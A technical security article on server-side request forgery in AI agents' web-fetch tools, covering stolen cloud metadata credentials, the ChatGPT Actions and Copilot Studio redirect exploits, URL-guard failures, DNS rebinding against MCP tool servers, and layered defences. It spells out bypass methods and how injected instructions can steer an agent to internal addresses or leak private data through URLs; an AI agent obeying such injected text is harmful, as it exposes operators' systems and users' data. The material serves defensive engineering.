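The loss can be larger on Kubernetes, a system that runs many containers across a group of machines, because the role belongs to the machine, which may host dozens of unrelated applications. Datadog reported in 2024 that one compromised container group could, by default, take the machine's credentials from the metadata service. In 10% of the clusters on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, the machines' role had dangerous permissions, with full administrator access in the worst cases.

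### The ChatGPT Actions flaw

In November 2025, the security engineer Jacob Krut published details of a flaw in ChatGPT that shows how a fixed header can fail. Paying ChatGPT users can build a "custom GPT", a version of the assistant for a particular purpose, and add Actions that connect it to outside services such as a weather forecast. The builder supplies the service's address and any login details, and OpenAI's servers send the requests.

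SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI did not properly validate these addresses. Krut, of Open Security, used the flaw to query the Azure metadata service behind ChatGPT.

*ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions* (Underhill, 2025) describes how Krut got around two obstacles to querying Azure's metadata service. First, Actions accepted only HTTPS addresses, while the metadata service uses unencrypted HTTP. Krut supplied an outside HTTPS address that redirected to the internal one, and OpenAI's servers followed the redirect. Second, Azure refused the request because it lacked a required header. The login settings let the builder choose a header's name and value, so Krut used them to add the required header. The reply contained an access token for Azure's management interface, issued to the managed identity of the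 machine that had sent the request.

Krut reported the flaw through OpenAI's bug bounty programme. OpenAI rated it as high severity and quickly patched it, and there is no sign that anyone else had used it. Underhill describes the token as privileged, but neither he nor SecurityWeek lists what the identity could do, so it is unclear how far an attacker could have gone inside OpenAI's systems.

The attacker in this case would have been the person configuring the tool, so the attack needed no prompt injection. As with Pydantic AI's attachments, the model did not choose the address and could not refuse it.

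The HTTPS rule applied to the address the user typed, not the one the server ended up contacting. Azure's header rule relied on outsiders being unable to set headers, but the settings page let them. The header rule did stop the first request that reached the metadata service, and it would probably have stopped the attack if Actions had supported only a fixed set of header names. Developers who let users add custom headers should therefore reject the names that cloud providers use, as well as checking the destination.

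### How many AWS machines still accept version 1

Version 2 protects a machine only if the customer requires its use. When AWS released version 2, both versions were on by default, and a machine that accepts either is as exposed to SSRF as one that has only version 1.

Datadog found that 21% of its customers' AWS machines required version 2 of the metadata service in 2023 and 32% did in September 2024. By its October 2025 study, the share had risen to about half (Tafani-Dereeper, *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*). The others still accepted version 1, except for a small number where the customer had turned the service off.

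Much of the rise came from AWS changing its defaults. InfoQ (2023) reported that new machine types would support only version 2 by default, and in March 2024 AWS added a setting that makes version 2 the default for all new machines in a region. But AWS notes that account-wide defaults do not change existing machines, so old servers that have not been rebuilt are most at risk. In September 2024, 10% of machines more than a year old required version 2, compared with 42% of those launched in the previous two weeks.

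In the same study, 70% of machines had used only version 2 for the previous two weeks, but just 32% required it. Turning version 1 off on the other 38% would apparently have broken nothing, although two weeks of records can miss a program that runs once a month. The remaining 30% are harder to switch. Datadog's *From Detection to Enforcement* (2024) describes how a company has to find each program that still uses version 1, work out which team owns it, and update and redeploy it. Outdated libraries are a common reason programs still use version 1.

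BeyondMachines, a security news site, describes a campaign from 13 to 25 March 2025 in which attackers, probably a single group or person, searched for websites on AWS with SSRF flaws and used those flaws to read credentials through version 1 of the metadata service. Attackers can use the same method on a chatbot with a fetch tool.

### Defences, from strongest to weakest

**The machine that runs the web tool should have no role.** The metadata service then has no role credentials to return, whatever the tool requests. Since the agent itself often needs a role, this usually means moving the web tool to a separate machine that only fetches pages. The metadata service there will still return other information, including any secrets in startup scripts or custom values. According to AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2*, every AWS machine also has an "instance identity role", with credentials that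 identify it to certain AWS services. AWS customers can switch the metadata service off completely, so the tool can get none of this information from it, but this breaks any program on the machine that relies on the service.

If the tool has to share a machine with a program that needs a role, the role should allow only what that program uses. This is hard because some permissions are broader than their names suggest. Tafani-Dereeper describes a ready-made AWS policy for AWS's software marketplace that an attacker can use to become an administrator of the whole account. Even a minimal role can give an attacker a lot of access. For example, an agent that answers questions about orders needs to read orders, so an attacker with its credential can read them too.

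Google Cloud lets a program ask for a token with fewer permissions than the role has. This limits the damage if the program leaks that token, but it doesn't help against SSRF, because a request that doesn't ask for a limited token still gets one with all the role's permissions.

Customers can also limit where a role's credentials work by setting up a data perimeter, a set of rules under which a cloud account accepts credentials only from expected networks or accounts. The account then rejects a stolen credential used from anywhere else. Datadog found some form of data perimeter at 55% of organisations in 2026, up from 40% a year earlier. Most had applied it to individual storage areas rather than their whole organisation, so a stolen credential may still work on everything else.

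AWS customers should require version 2 of the metadata service, which stops forged requests in which the attacker controls only the address, or only the address and the headers. They have to turn version 1 off on existing machines one by one or by script, and should keep the hop limit at 1 wherever no container needs a role. AWS labels every credential with the version of the service that issued it, so customers who can't turn version 1 off yet can write a policy that rejects its credentials, which prevents an attacker from using a stolen one.

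Microsoft's Metadata Security Protocol for Azure is stricter. A program on the machine intercepts each request to the metadata service and signs it only if the process that sent it is on an allowlist. The service rejects unsigned requests, so an attacker can't get credentials just by setting the right headers. By default, though, Microsoft leaves the main metadata service open to every user on the machine, and customers must write the allowlist themselves. The check also doesn't help when the web tool runs inside a process that needs the credentials for its ordinary work, because the forged request then comes from a permitted process, which is another instance of Hardy's confused deputy problem.

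**Blocking the address** with a firewall rule on the machine can stop the web tool's process from contacting the metadata service. AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* suggests such rules for some or all processes. A working rule stops every request in the table, including those that get past version 2. This defense comes last because it can fail silently. If someone disables or bypasses the rule, the service answers again, and nobody may notice until a credential is stolen. The rule also has to cover the service's IPv6 address on machines where the customer has enabled it.

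Blocking the metadata address in the tool's own code is weaker than blocking it with a firewall rule, because the code has to recognise the destination in every form it can take. OpenAI's servers required HTTPS but still reached an unencrypted internal address, and Pydantic AI's first fix left a way to reach the metadata service. If a web tool runs on a machine with a powerful role, this check shouldn't be the only protection for the role's credentials.

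## Checking an address before the request is sent

A firewall rule can block a web tool from reaching the metadata service, but the tool can often reach many other internal addresses, on networks its author has never seen. The tool's own address guard has to refuse requests to those addresses. A guard may be only a few dozen lines long, but it is easy to write one that passes its tests and still lets an attacker through.

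### The steps of a guard

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, covers SSRF in its list of the ten main risks to web applications. OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021) tells developers to permit only listed schemes, ports and destinations, and to make sure that the URL they check is the URL they use. A tool that reads the open web can't list its destinations. For such cases GitHub's *Full server-side request forgery* recommends verifying the IP address behind each name and then connecting to that same address. Together, this advice gives the following procedure for a tool that may read any public site:

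1. Parse the URL once, with the parser that the connection code will use, and keep the parts. No later step goes back to the original text.
2. Refuse any scheme except http and https. If the tool only reads ordinary websites, refuse unusual ports as well.
3. Normalise the host, which means converting it to a single standard spelling. If the host is a numerical IP address, convert it to the number it stands for.
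4. Look up every IPv4 and IPv6 address that DNS lists for the host.
5. Classify each address as public or not.
6. Refuse the request if any address is not public, or if the lookup returned none.
7. Give a checked address to the connection code, which connects to it without a second lookup. The host name goes along too, because the web server uses it to choose the right site and the tool needs it to check the site's certificate.

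If the reply is a redirect, the new URL has to go through all seven steps.

A guard needs an explicit rule to reject empty lookups because many programming languages treat "every address in this list is public" as true when the list is empty. A guard that relies on that test alone would approve a name it had failed to look up, and the connection code might then do its own lookup and succeed. The Python guide by dipsylala blocks the request on any DNS error for this reason.

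### How guards fail

The crudest check compares the text of the URL with a list of forbidden hosts. An attacker can bypass it by using their own domain name to reach the same service or by writing the service's numerical address differently. OWASP advises against both blocklists and regular expressions (text-matching patterns) because attackers have ready-made collections of bypasses. Its later Proactive Controls (2024) also warn about character transformations, in which software converts one character into another after the check. Normalising the host before the check prevents much of this.

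Text comparison can also fail when it is used to check for permitted sites. LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, includes a crawler that follows links from a starting page and is supposed to stay on the same site. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-26019* (2026), the crawler only tested whether each link began with the same text as the starting URL. Anyone who controlled part of a crawled page could therefore lead the crawler to a different domain whose name started with the same characters. LangChain's developers fixed the comparison in version 1.1.14 in February 2026. Two weeks later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-27795* (2026) recorded a way around the fix that used redirects.

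A check can also fail if the URL is parsed twice. AutoGPT, an open-source agent, used one Python library to read the host for its check and another to send the request. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-0454* (2025), the two could find different hosts in the same specially crafted URL, so the request could go to a host that the check had not approved. The flaw had a severity score of 7.5 and was fixed in AutoGPT 0.4.0. Libraries can disagree even when neither has a bug, because two URL standards are in use and libraries treat malformed input differently. A stricter check in the first library would not have removed the disagreement, so the guard should pass the parts it has already parsed to the code that sends the request.

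A URL can refer to a file on the server's own disk instead of a machine on the network. Crawl4AI is an open-source crawler that prepares web pages for language models, and its server version can return a page as HTML, a screenshot or a PDF. Before version 0.8.0, these functions also accepted file addresses, as OSV's *CVE-2026-26217* (2026) describes, so an outsider without an account could read configuration files and other sensitive data. A file address usually has no host to look up, so a guard that checks only hosts may not block it. NVD's *CVE-2026-26217* (2026) classifies the flaw as path traversal (reaching files outside a permitted folder), not SSRF, so a search for SSRF flaws by category number will miss it.

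An otherwise sound guard can be bypassed if it checks only the first of a domain name's addresses. Large websites often publish several addresses for one name so that visitors can use another if one fails. The connection code may pick an address the guard didn't check, or fall back to one when the first doesn't answer. An attacker can publish one public and one internal address for a domain and wait for the code to use the internal one. A guard that pins the connection to an address it has checked could safely discard the internal address and connect to the public one. Refusing the whole request is simpler, though, and a legitimate public site has little reason to publish an internal address.

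### Deciding whether an address is public

Developers usually remember the private, loopback and link-local ranges, but these are only part of the list. Cotton explains in *Special-Purpose IP Address Registries* that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, occasionally reserves a block of addresses for a special purpose. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps the official registers of these blocks.

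IANA's *IPv4 Special-Purpose Address Space* (2009), last updated in October 2025, lists 25 address blocks. IANA records whether each block is "globally reachable", meaning that routers may forward traffic for it beyond one administrative domain, such as a company's network. Nineteen blocks are not globally reachable, five are, and one withdrawn block has no recorded value. The nineteen cover about 7.5% of all IPv4 addresses. An agent that refuses requests to them loses almost nothing, since public websites can't use those addresses.

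One of the nineteen is the "shared address space", about four million addresses that internet providers use between their own equipment and their customers' routers. Python's standard library classifies these addresses as neither private nor globally reachable. A guard that blocks only private addresses therefore lets them through, while one that allows only globally reachable addresses stops them. The register leaves out multicast addresses, which deliver a packet to a group of machines, so a guard has to refuse those separately.

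IPv6 addresses are harder to check than IPv4 addresses. The IPv6 register from IANA (2006) had 24 entries in October 2024, including two blocks that were reserved in 2024 and are not globally reachable. A tool that uses a copy of the list from 2023 would be missing both. A guard can avoid this problem by using a maintained library.

Five of the 24 entries are blocks whose addresses can contain an IPv4 address, which helps IPv4 and IPv6 systems work together. But the IPv6 address can look harmless while the IPv4 address inside it is internal. IANA's reachability value isn't enough to identify these cases, because it is "true" for one of the five blocks, "false" for two and "not applicable" for two. The guard has to extract the inner address and classify that as well.

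Refusing all five blocks would be simpler, but it can break legitimate access. Some networks give their machines only IPv6 addresses and use one of these blocks to reach IPv4-only websites. If an agent's guard refused that block on such a network, the agent would be unable to reach a large part of the web.

OSV's *CVE-2026-43929* describes a Node.js library, written to prevent SSRF, that failed to detect private IPv4 addresses inside IPv6 ones. Its pattern expected the inner address to be four numbers separated by dots, but Node's URL parser had already rewritten it in another notation, so the pattern never matched any real input. Addresses in all seven private IPv4 ranges it should have caught got through in this form, including the range that contains the metadata service. A developer who tested the pattern by itself, on addresses typed in by hand, would probably have seen it work.

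The guard can classify an address correctly and still let a web tool reach an internal machine, because "globally reachable" describes how routers may treat a block of addresses, not what a firewall does. Many organisations give internal machines ordinary public IPv6 addresses and rely on a firewall to keep strangers out, but a web tool behind that firewall can contact those machines. The same problem arises with an outside service that accepts requests only from the company's own addresses. No general-purpose library can identify these cases, so the operator has to add the organisation's own ranges to the ones the guard refuses.

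### Using a maintained library

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises developers not to write IP validation by hand, because attackers use encoding tricks that custom parsers often miss. This is sound advice, but the Node.js flaw shows that a package's stated purpose doesn't guarantee that it works correctly.

Microsoft publishes AntiSSRF, a free library for .NET and Node.js. A developer creates a policy, such as one that allows only external destinations, and Microsoft's instructions for .NET show how to attach it to the program's HTTP client. Attaching the policy to the client matters more than the list of address ranges that comes with the library. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft AntiSSRF open-source library helps block server-side request forgery*, the library validates network connections as well as URLs. If a function only labels a piece of text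 "safe" or "unsafe", the developer must still make sure that the connection goes to the approved destination, a step AutoGPT got wrong. For PHP, Nette's *SSRF Protection* documents separate classes for checking URLs and IP addresses.

A developer choosing a library can ask whether it looks up names itself, checks all the addresses it finds, and controls the connection. If it doesn't control the connection, the developer still has to write the final step of the guard.

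### Allowlists and blocklists

Even with the address check, the guard for the open web is a blocklist, because it permits every destination outside certain address ranges. OWASP advises against blocklists and doesn't exempt lists of address ranges, but its reason applies much less strongly to them. Attackers get past a list of host names by writing the same destination in a new way, whereas after the lookup the guard compares a numeric address with published ranges. Most of the remaining work is keeping the ranges current and dealing with internal services on public addresses.

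An allowlist of hosts avoids these problems because the guard doesn't need to recognise what is dangerous. It also limits where an injected instruction can send private data. A support agent that reads one company's help pages loses nothing under an allowlist, but a research agent becomes nearly useless, and each refusal creates pressure to widen the list. Once the list includes large hosting platforms, where anyone can publish, it gives much less protection.

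An agent that needs both company data and the open web can have two separate tools. One has an allowlist and runs where it can reach company data, and the other browses the open web from a place where it can't reach any internal systems. A single tool with a loose allowlist would expose the company's network to the risks of the open web.

OWASP also advises against returning raw responses to the requester. A web tool can follow this advice only in part because it has to return the page's text. But it can omit the response headers and replace detailed connection errors with a generic message, so that someone scanning ports learns less.

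### An example with three permitted hosts

For example, an agent on a company network might answer programmers' questions from three public manuals: Python's, PostgreSQL's and Mozilla's guide to web development. Its guard requires HTTPS and compares the whole normalised host with each entry in an allowlist of the three manuals' host names. The table shows the guard's decisions on four ordinary requests.

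| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A page of the Python manual, over HTTPS | Allowed | The host is on the list and all its addresses are public |
| The project's own README, as a file on the local disk | Refused | The scheme is not HTTPS |
| A tutorial on a programmer's public blog | Refused | The host is not on the list |
| A page of the PostgreSQL manual, where the company's DNS sends that name to an internal copy | Refused | The host is on the list but its address is private |

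An allowlist also blocks legitimate requests, such as one to a blog that might have had the best answer. The tool can reduce this problem by giving the model a list of the sites it may use. The guard should also check the host against the allowlist before looking up its address, because a lookup can reveal the hostname to the domain's owner, and an injected instruction could make the model put private data in that name.

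The internal copy of the PostgreSQL manual is the most awkward case, since the developer probably wants the agent to read it. Permitting one host at one exact address, with the other checks left in place, is safer than skipping the address check for any host on the list. Skipping the check would let anyone who can change the DNS entry for a listed host send the agent to any internal service. Pydantic AI's first repair left a similar gap.

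### Letting the model name a document

With an allowlist, the code still has to interpret a URL written by the model. The design Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommended for their concert application is stronger because the model supplies only an identifier, such as a document number.

GitHub gives two ways to keep input from directing a request to an arbitrary host. In the first, the input selects from fixed strings that the developer wrote. GitHub's example uses a region code to choose between two server names, with a default for any unrecognised code. No outside text enters the URL, so an attacker cannot disguise an address in it. In the second, the code checks that an identifier from the input contains only letters and digits, then inserts it into a URL with a fixed host.

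The check on letters and digits is essential because punctuation in an identifier can change which page the request reaches. In GitHub's example, this turns a request for a user's details into a transfer of funds. GitHub calls this partial SSRF, because the attacker controls part of the URL, and considers it often much harder to exploit than full control. But if the code puts unchecked input into the host name, the right punctuation can end the name early and give the attacker control of the whole destination. Microsoft's AntiSSRF documentation makes the same point about workspace names and other identifiers that don't look like URLs. Developers should validate them whenever they become part of one.

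For the documentation agent, a program could index the three manuals each night and give every page a number. The agent would have one tool that searches the index and returns titles with their numbers, and another that returns the page with a given number. An injected instruction could make the agent open the wrong page, but it could not make the agent request an internal address, because the tool accepts only page numbers. However, new pages would be missing until the next night, and someone would have to maintain the index.

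A weaker version works for research on the open web. The search tool numbers its results, the model requests a result by number, and the code looks up the URL. The model then can't alter a URL to carry private data or write its own. But strangers publish the pages in the search results and choose where their domain names point, so each request still needs the full address guard. The nightly indexing program needs it too, because it follows links it finds in pages.

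## Redirects and DNS rebinding

An address guard can classify every address correctly and still fail if the destination changes after the guard checks it but before the tool connects. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

A request's destination can change through a redirect or DNS rebinding. Syed lists both as ways to bypass a guard that blocks only the metadata service's literal address, and cites public bug reports about a fetch server in the MCP project's own repository. That server reportedly did not check IP addresses, so an attacker didn't need either method. Redirects and rebinding matter most to developers who have already written a guard and assume it is sufficient.

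DNS rebinding also works against tool servers on a user's own computer. In that case, the attacker uses a web page in the user's browser rather than the agent, and the defences are different.

### How a redirect gets past a guard

Websites use redirects to move visitors from HTTP to HTTPS, add a missing slash to an address, or forward old links after a reorganisation. A fetch tool that refused all redirects would fail on many harmless pages, so most HTTP libraries follow them without involving the code that made the request. The guard checks the URL that the model wrote. If the library requests that URL and gets a redirect, it requests the new URL and returns the final page without the guard checking the new URL.

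Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* describes a 2024 case in which a redirect got past an otherwise fairly good guard. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom chatbots, let builders make a chatbot send a web request whenever a user typed a certain phrase. Researchers at Tenable, a security company, pointed such a request at Azure's metadata service. The guard refused the service's address, a disguised version of it, and a domain name that resolved to it. But it allowed a request to Tenable's own server, which redirected to the metadata service.

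The researchers still had to satisfy Azure's two header rules. Copilot Studio let builders set the required header. It also added a forwarding header automatically, but weak handling of header values let the researchers neutralise it. They obtained an access token for the machine's managed identity and used it to find an internal database and its master keys, which gave read and write access. The database accepted connections only from Microsoft's infrastructure, where Copilot Studio ran, so the researchers sent their database requests through the chatbot as well.

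Tenable found that different customers shared this infrastructure, although no other customer's data appeared immediately accessible. Microsoft classed the flaw, CVE-2024-38206, as a critical information disclosure and quickly began to address it. Tenable's researchers had already used the same redirect trick on Azure AI Studio, Azure ML Studio and Azure Health Bot. A year later, OpenAI's servers had the same flaw in ChatGPT Actions. Developers who write a guard from scratch seem quite likely to forget to check redirects.

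### A fixed host is not enough

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, an open-source tool server that connects agents to company data, had a redirect flaw even though its general HTTP tool restricts what callers control. The developer configures the backend that receives the requests, and the caller supplies only parameters, such as part of the path. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 sanitised those parameters but did not limit redirects or check the destination's IP address.

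Some websites have an open redirect, a page that forwards visitors to whatever address the link contains. If the configured backend had one, a crafted parameter could send the toolbox through it to an internal service. The parameter could come directly from an attacker or from a prompt injection in data the agent had read.

The security vendor IONIX's page *CVE-2026-14540* describes the fix in version 1.5.0, released on 18 June 2026, which added SSRFGuard, a component that checks IP addresses when the toolbox starts and protects against rebinding. Operators can allow private networks, allow particular address ranges, or block additional ones. A database toolbox often needs to contact private addresses, so blocking them all would make it useless for some customers. An operator who needs one internal backend should allow its exact range, because allowing private networks in general would probably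 let a redirect reach every other machine on them.

Google rated the flaw 8.0, lowering the score because nobody had reported an attack. MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) includes an assessment by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, which listed no known exploitation on 31 July. IONIX mentions "ongoing exploitation attempts" without details, in what looks like standard wording. Google also scored the flaw as causing no harm to other systems, which is odd because its main danger is that it reaches them.

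### A repair that checked only the first address

The Markdownify tool server needed a second advisory because of redirects. Snyk's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package, versions* (2025) describes the original flaw, CVE-2025-5276, in which the tools for converting web pages, Bing searches and YouTube pages would request any address and return the reply. When the security company published this advisory in May 2025, the maintainers had added a fix to the source code but had not released a package containing it.

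In December, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-65512* (2025) recorded that attackers could get around the new block on private addresses with host names and chains of redirects, and rated the flaw 7.5. Both bypasses confirm the user's earlier complaint that the check was minimal. They suggest that the new code examined the address written in the URL without checking where the host name resolved or where the redirects led.

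### Following redirects by hand

The tool can keep control of each redirect, or hop, if its own code does what the library would have done:

1. Turn off automatic redirects in the HTTP library.
2. Send the request. If the reply is a redirect, read the new URL, which may be only a path and then has to be combined with the current URL.
3. Stop with an error if the tool has reached its maximum number of hops. Five is enough for almost any real page, and a limit prevents a hostile site from keeping the tool busy with an endless chain.
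4. Run the whole guard on the new URL, including the allowlist if there is one.
5. If the scheme, host or port has changed, remove credentials, cookies and any custom headers that might contain secrets. Don't send the request body on to the new host either.
6. Request the new URL and repeat from step 2.

The Model Context Protocol security guidance also recommends validating each redirect hop when a client fetches login addresses. Checking only the final URL after the library has followed every redirect is simpler, but by then the library has already sent the request to the internal service. In TicketOracle, a single request deleted a user even though the reply was empty.

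Developers often overlook the credentials that a redirect can expose. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* lists a 2026 flaw in the MCP project's Python software development kit (SDK), which many developers use to build clients and tool servers. The client followed redirects to any host and forwarded custom headers, such as one containing an API key. On 307 and 308 redirects, it also resent the request body. Many HTTP libraries drop the standard authorisation header when the host changes, but they can't identify custom headers that contain secrets.

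According to Model Context Protocol's *Client transports*, the SDK's client now follows a redirect only if the scheme, host and port stay the same, or if the redirect upgrades HTTP to HTTPS on the same host. Any other redirect produces an error that includes the new URL, so the developer can configure it if it is correct. The rule applies even if the developer supplies an HTTP client with its own redirect setting.

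Refusing all redirects works well for a program that talks to one known server, but a research agent would lose too many pages. As a compromise, the tool can follow redirects within a site and return any other redirect's target URL to the model. The model can then request that URL with a new tool call, which goes through the guard and appears in the log like any other.

Secrets can also leak without a redirect. OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* concerns a different MCP Toolbox tool, which fetched further pages of health records from a URL the caller supplied. The tool did not check the URL, and its connection code added Google Cloud credentials to every request, whatever the host, so removing credentials on redirects would not have helped. It's safer to add each credential only to requests for the host it belongs to, which also keeps it out of redirects to other hosts.

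### Permitted sites that forward visitors

Reputable websites often redirect visitors. Login pages return people to where they came from, newsletters count clicks through tracking links, and link shorteners forward every visitor. If the guard checks only the first URL, anyone who finds a redirecting page on a permitted site can use it to reach a destination that isn't on the allowlist. MCP Toolbox had this weakness with an allowlist of just one host.

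Unchecked redirects can also leak private data. An injected instruction can make the model write a URL on a permitted site that redirects to the attacker's site, with the user's details in the part that gets forwarded. The guard allows the request because the host is permitted, and the attacker's server logs the details. Checking each hop's host against the allowlist would stop this, but checking only its IP address would not.

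If the guard checks every redirect against a list of permitted hosts, an agent that reads three programming manuals would occasionally fail on a harmless page. For example, if the PostgreSQL project moved part of its manual to a new host and redirected old links there, the guard would block the new host until somebody added it to the list. It's better to log the blocked host and have a person decide whether to add it than to trust any redirect that starts from a permitted site, because such a redirect could lead to an internal address.

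Rechecking redirects doesn't help when a permitted site offers a translation or preview service that fetches another page and returns its text under the site's own name, because the tool receives no redirect to check. Such a service can't normally reach the tool's internal network, so the SSRF risk is small, but it can pass on hostile text or send private data to other sites. Developers should find out whether a site offers such a service before permitting it.

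### The two lookups in DNS rebinding

DNS rebinding takes advantage of a guard that looks up a name and then gives the original URL to an HTTP library, which looks it up again. The events run in this order:

| Moment | What happens in the tool | What DNS returns for the name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The guard looks up the host name | A public address |
| 2 | The guard classifies the address and approves the request | No lookup |
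| 3 | The HTTP library receives the URL and looks up the name again | An internal address |
| 4 | The library connects and sends the request | No lookup |

The attack can work even if only milliseconds pass between the two lookups, because the attacker runs the domain's DNS server and can have it give a different answer the second time. The attacker also decides how long other computers may cache an answer, and can ask them not to cache it at all.

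DNS caching can hide a rebinding flaw in testing. Some computers keep DNS answers for a while, so the second lookup returns the first answer and the attack fails. A guard might therefore seem safe on a developer's laptop but be vulnerable in a container that doesn't cache answers. Testing a domain that always resolves to an internal address isn't enough either. Copilot Studio's guard refused one, which shows that it checked the resolved address but not that the connection would use the same address.

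### Pinning

Pinning, the last step of the guard, removes the second DNS lookup, so the domain's owner can't affect that request by changing the record afterwards.

Replacing the host name in the URL with the approved IP address breaks HTTPS. A server proves its identity with a certificate for its host name, but the library compares that certificate with the IP address in the URL and normally rejects the connection. A developer might then turn off certificate checks, which would let anyone on the network path impersonate the site.

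The host name also has to appear in the request itself and in the message that opens the encrypted connection, so the address check belongs in the step that opens the connection. Many HTTP libraries let a developer replace the function that turns a host name into an IP address. The replacement returns only approved addresses, while the URL keeps its host name and the certificate check works as usual. It also covers retries, because the library has to call the function again for each new lookup. However, some libraries skip the function when the URL already contains an IP address, so the guard has to check those URLs separately.

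A proxy can make pinning useless. Many companies send outgoing web traffic through a proxy, a server that makes requests on behalf of other machines. The tool gives the proxy a host name and the proxy does its own lookup, so it may connect to a different address from the one the guard checked. Many HTTP libraries take proxy settings from their environment, so an operator can switch off the protection without touching the tool's code. The tool should either ignore those settings or rely on a proxy that checks addresses itself. The Model Context Protocol guidance suggests such a proxy for clients that run on servers.

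Requiring HTTPS gives some protection against rebinding even without pinning. If the library connects to an internal service, that service normally can't present a valid certificate for the attacker's domain, so the library closes the connection before sending the request. An attacker may still learn from the error or the delay that a service is listening at that address. The HTTPS requirement also has to apply to every redirect, and ChatGPT Actions failed to enforce it there. This protection isn't available for sites that only support HTTP.

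### When a web page attacks a local tool server

In the attacks described so far, the tool makes the forged request. DNS rebinding can also make a user's browser send requests to a tool server on the same computer. The user only has to open a malicious web page, and neither an agent nor a model takes part.

Browsers normally protect against this with the same-origin policy, which stops a page from reading replies from a different origin. An origin is a combination of scheme, host name and port. The browser compares names, not IP addresses, and rebinding exploits this:

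1. The user opens a page on the attacker's domain, which resolves to the attacker's public server.
2. The domain's owner changes its address to loopback.
3. A script on the page sends another request to the same domain. The browser connects to the user's own computer, where a tool server is listening.
4. The scheme, name and port have not changed, so the browser lets the script read the reply.

The script can then use the tool server much as an agent would. DaleSeo (2026), in *DNS rebinding vulnerability in rmcp Streamable HTTP server transport*, warns that the script could list and call any tool the server offers. On a programmer's computer, those tools may read files or query a company database. Listening only on loopback does not protect the server, because the browser runs on the same machine.

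Google's MCP Toolbox had this problem too. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-11624* (2026), versions before 0.25.0 could not restrict the host names under which the toolbox accepted requests. Google rated the flaw 9.4. Version 0.25.0 added a setting for permitted hosts alongside an existing one for permitted origins. But Rapid7's *CVE-2026-11624* notes that both settings accept everything by default, so that existing installations keep working, and that the toolbox only prints a warning at startup. Operators therefore have to fill in both lists after upgrading.

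A related flaw remained in an older way of connecting to the toolbox. ReleaseAlert's *googleapis/mcp-toolbox* records that Google's developers had accidentally left in a header that allows any website to read the reply in a browser. The lists of permitted hosts and origins were supposed to prevent that.

### Protection that was off by default

The MCP project's Python SDK could check for DNS rebinding, but the check was off by default. GitHub's *ghsa-9h52-p55h-vw2f* (2 December 2025) explains that servers were vulnerable if they ran on the local machine over HTTP without authentication and used the default settings, a setup beginners are likely to have.

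According to GitLab, version 1.23.0 fixes this by automatically turning on the protection for servers that listen on the local machine and are built with FastMCP, the SDK's simpler interface. Developers who build a server from the SDK's lower-level parts still have to set up the protection themselves. Servers that communicate through stdio were never affected. The client starts them as programs on the same computer and exchanges text with them directly, so they have no network port for a browser to contact.

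On the same day, GitHub's *GHSA-w48q-cv73-mx4w* (2025) reported the same default in the MCP SDK for TypeScript. The Rust SDK did not check the Host header until version 1.4.0, according to DaleSeo's April 2026 advisory. According to GitLab's list of Python advisories, the Python SDK's older WebSocket connection, since deprecated, also lacked this check, so a developer could have turned on the SDK's protection and still left that connection unprotected.

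The severity scores are hard to compare. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1617* (2026) gives the Python flaw 7.6, compared with 9.4 for the toolbox, though a malicious page exploits both in the same way. Only the toolbox's score includes harm to the systems behind the server, which it rates as serious, although servers built with the Python SDK also connect to databases and other services.

### Host and Origin checks

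Two headers let a local tool server recognise a rebinding attack. The Host header contains the hostname from the URL the browser requested. In a rebinding attack, that is the attacker's domain, whereas a legitimate local client uses "localhost" or a loopback address. The Origin header identifies the site whose script sent the request. Browsers don't let scripts change either header.

According to a change posted on GitHub, a server built with the MCP project's Go SDK returns an error if a connection arrives on a loopback address and its Host header contains anything other than a local name. This check is on by default, although developers can turn it off. It does not cover a tool server that the browser reaches at a private network address, such as one on another machine in the office, so the operator of that server has to list its permitted host names.

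Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the current specification for connecting over the web, requires servers to validate the Origin header on all incoming connections and to refuse a request if the header is present and invalid. A request without the header can therefore pass. Browsers generally omit it from simple GET requests that stay within one origin, and after rebinding, the browser treats the request as one of these. They do include it in POST requests. The July 2026 revision removed the GET endpoint and requires clients to send every message by POST, so a server that follows it should always receive an Origin header from a browser. Servers that still support older versions should check Host as well.

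Another program on the computer can set both headers to any value, so checking them protects only against malicious web pages. Authentication protects against other programs too. If the server requires a secret token with each request, a malicious page won't have it, and the browser won't supply it for the attacker's domain. The specification recommends authentication for all connections but doesn't require it, and many people who run a tool server for themselves probably see no reason to set it up.

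The specification also recommends that local servers listen only on loopback. This blocks requests from other machines on the network, but not from a page in the user's browser. For a server that only one client uses, stdio is the simplest choice, and the protocol's security guidance recommends it.

### Permission prompts in browsers

Browser makers have started to block such requests. Since version 142, Chrome has asked for permission when a public website tries to contact a local address, according to Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026). Version 145 split the permission in two, one for the local network and one for the user's own machine. Version 147 extended it to WebSocket and WebTransport, which keep a connection open for messages in both directions. A temporary policy lets companies opt out, and Google scheduled its removal for version 152.

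Mozilla gradually introduced a similar prompt in Firefox, starting with desktop version 151 (*Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2*, 2026). It turned the prompt on for all users in version 153, and CyberInsider reports that version 154 extended it to WebSocket connections in August 2026.

Safari was behind in July 2026, when Gower (2026) proposed the check for its engine, WebKit, in *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub*. Gower noted that no permission prompt existed yet. Until one does, the code treats any request that would need permission as denied.

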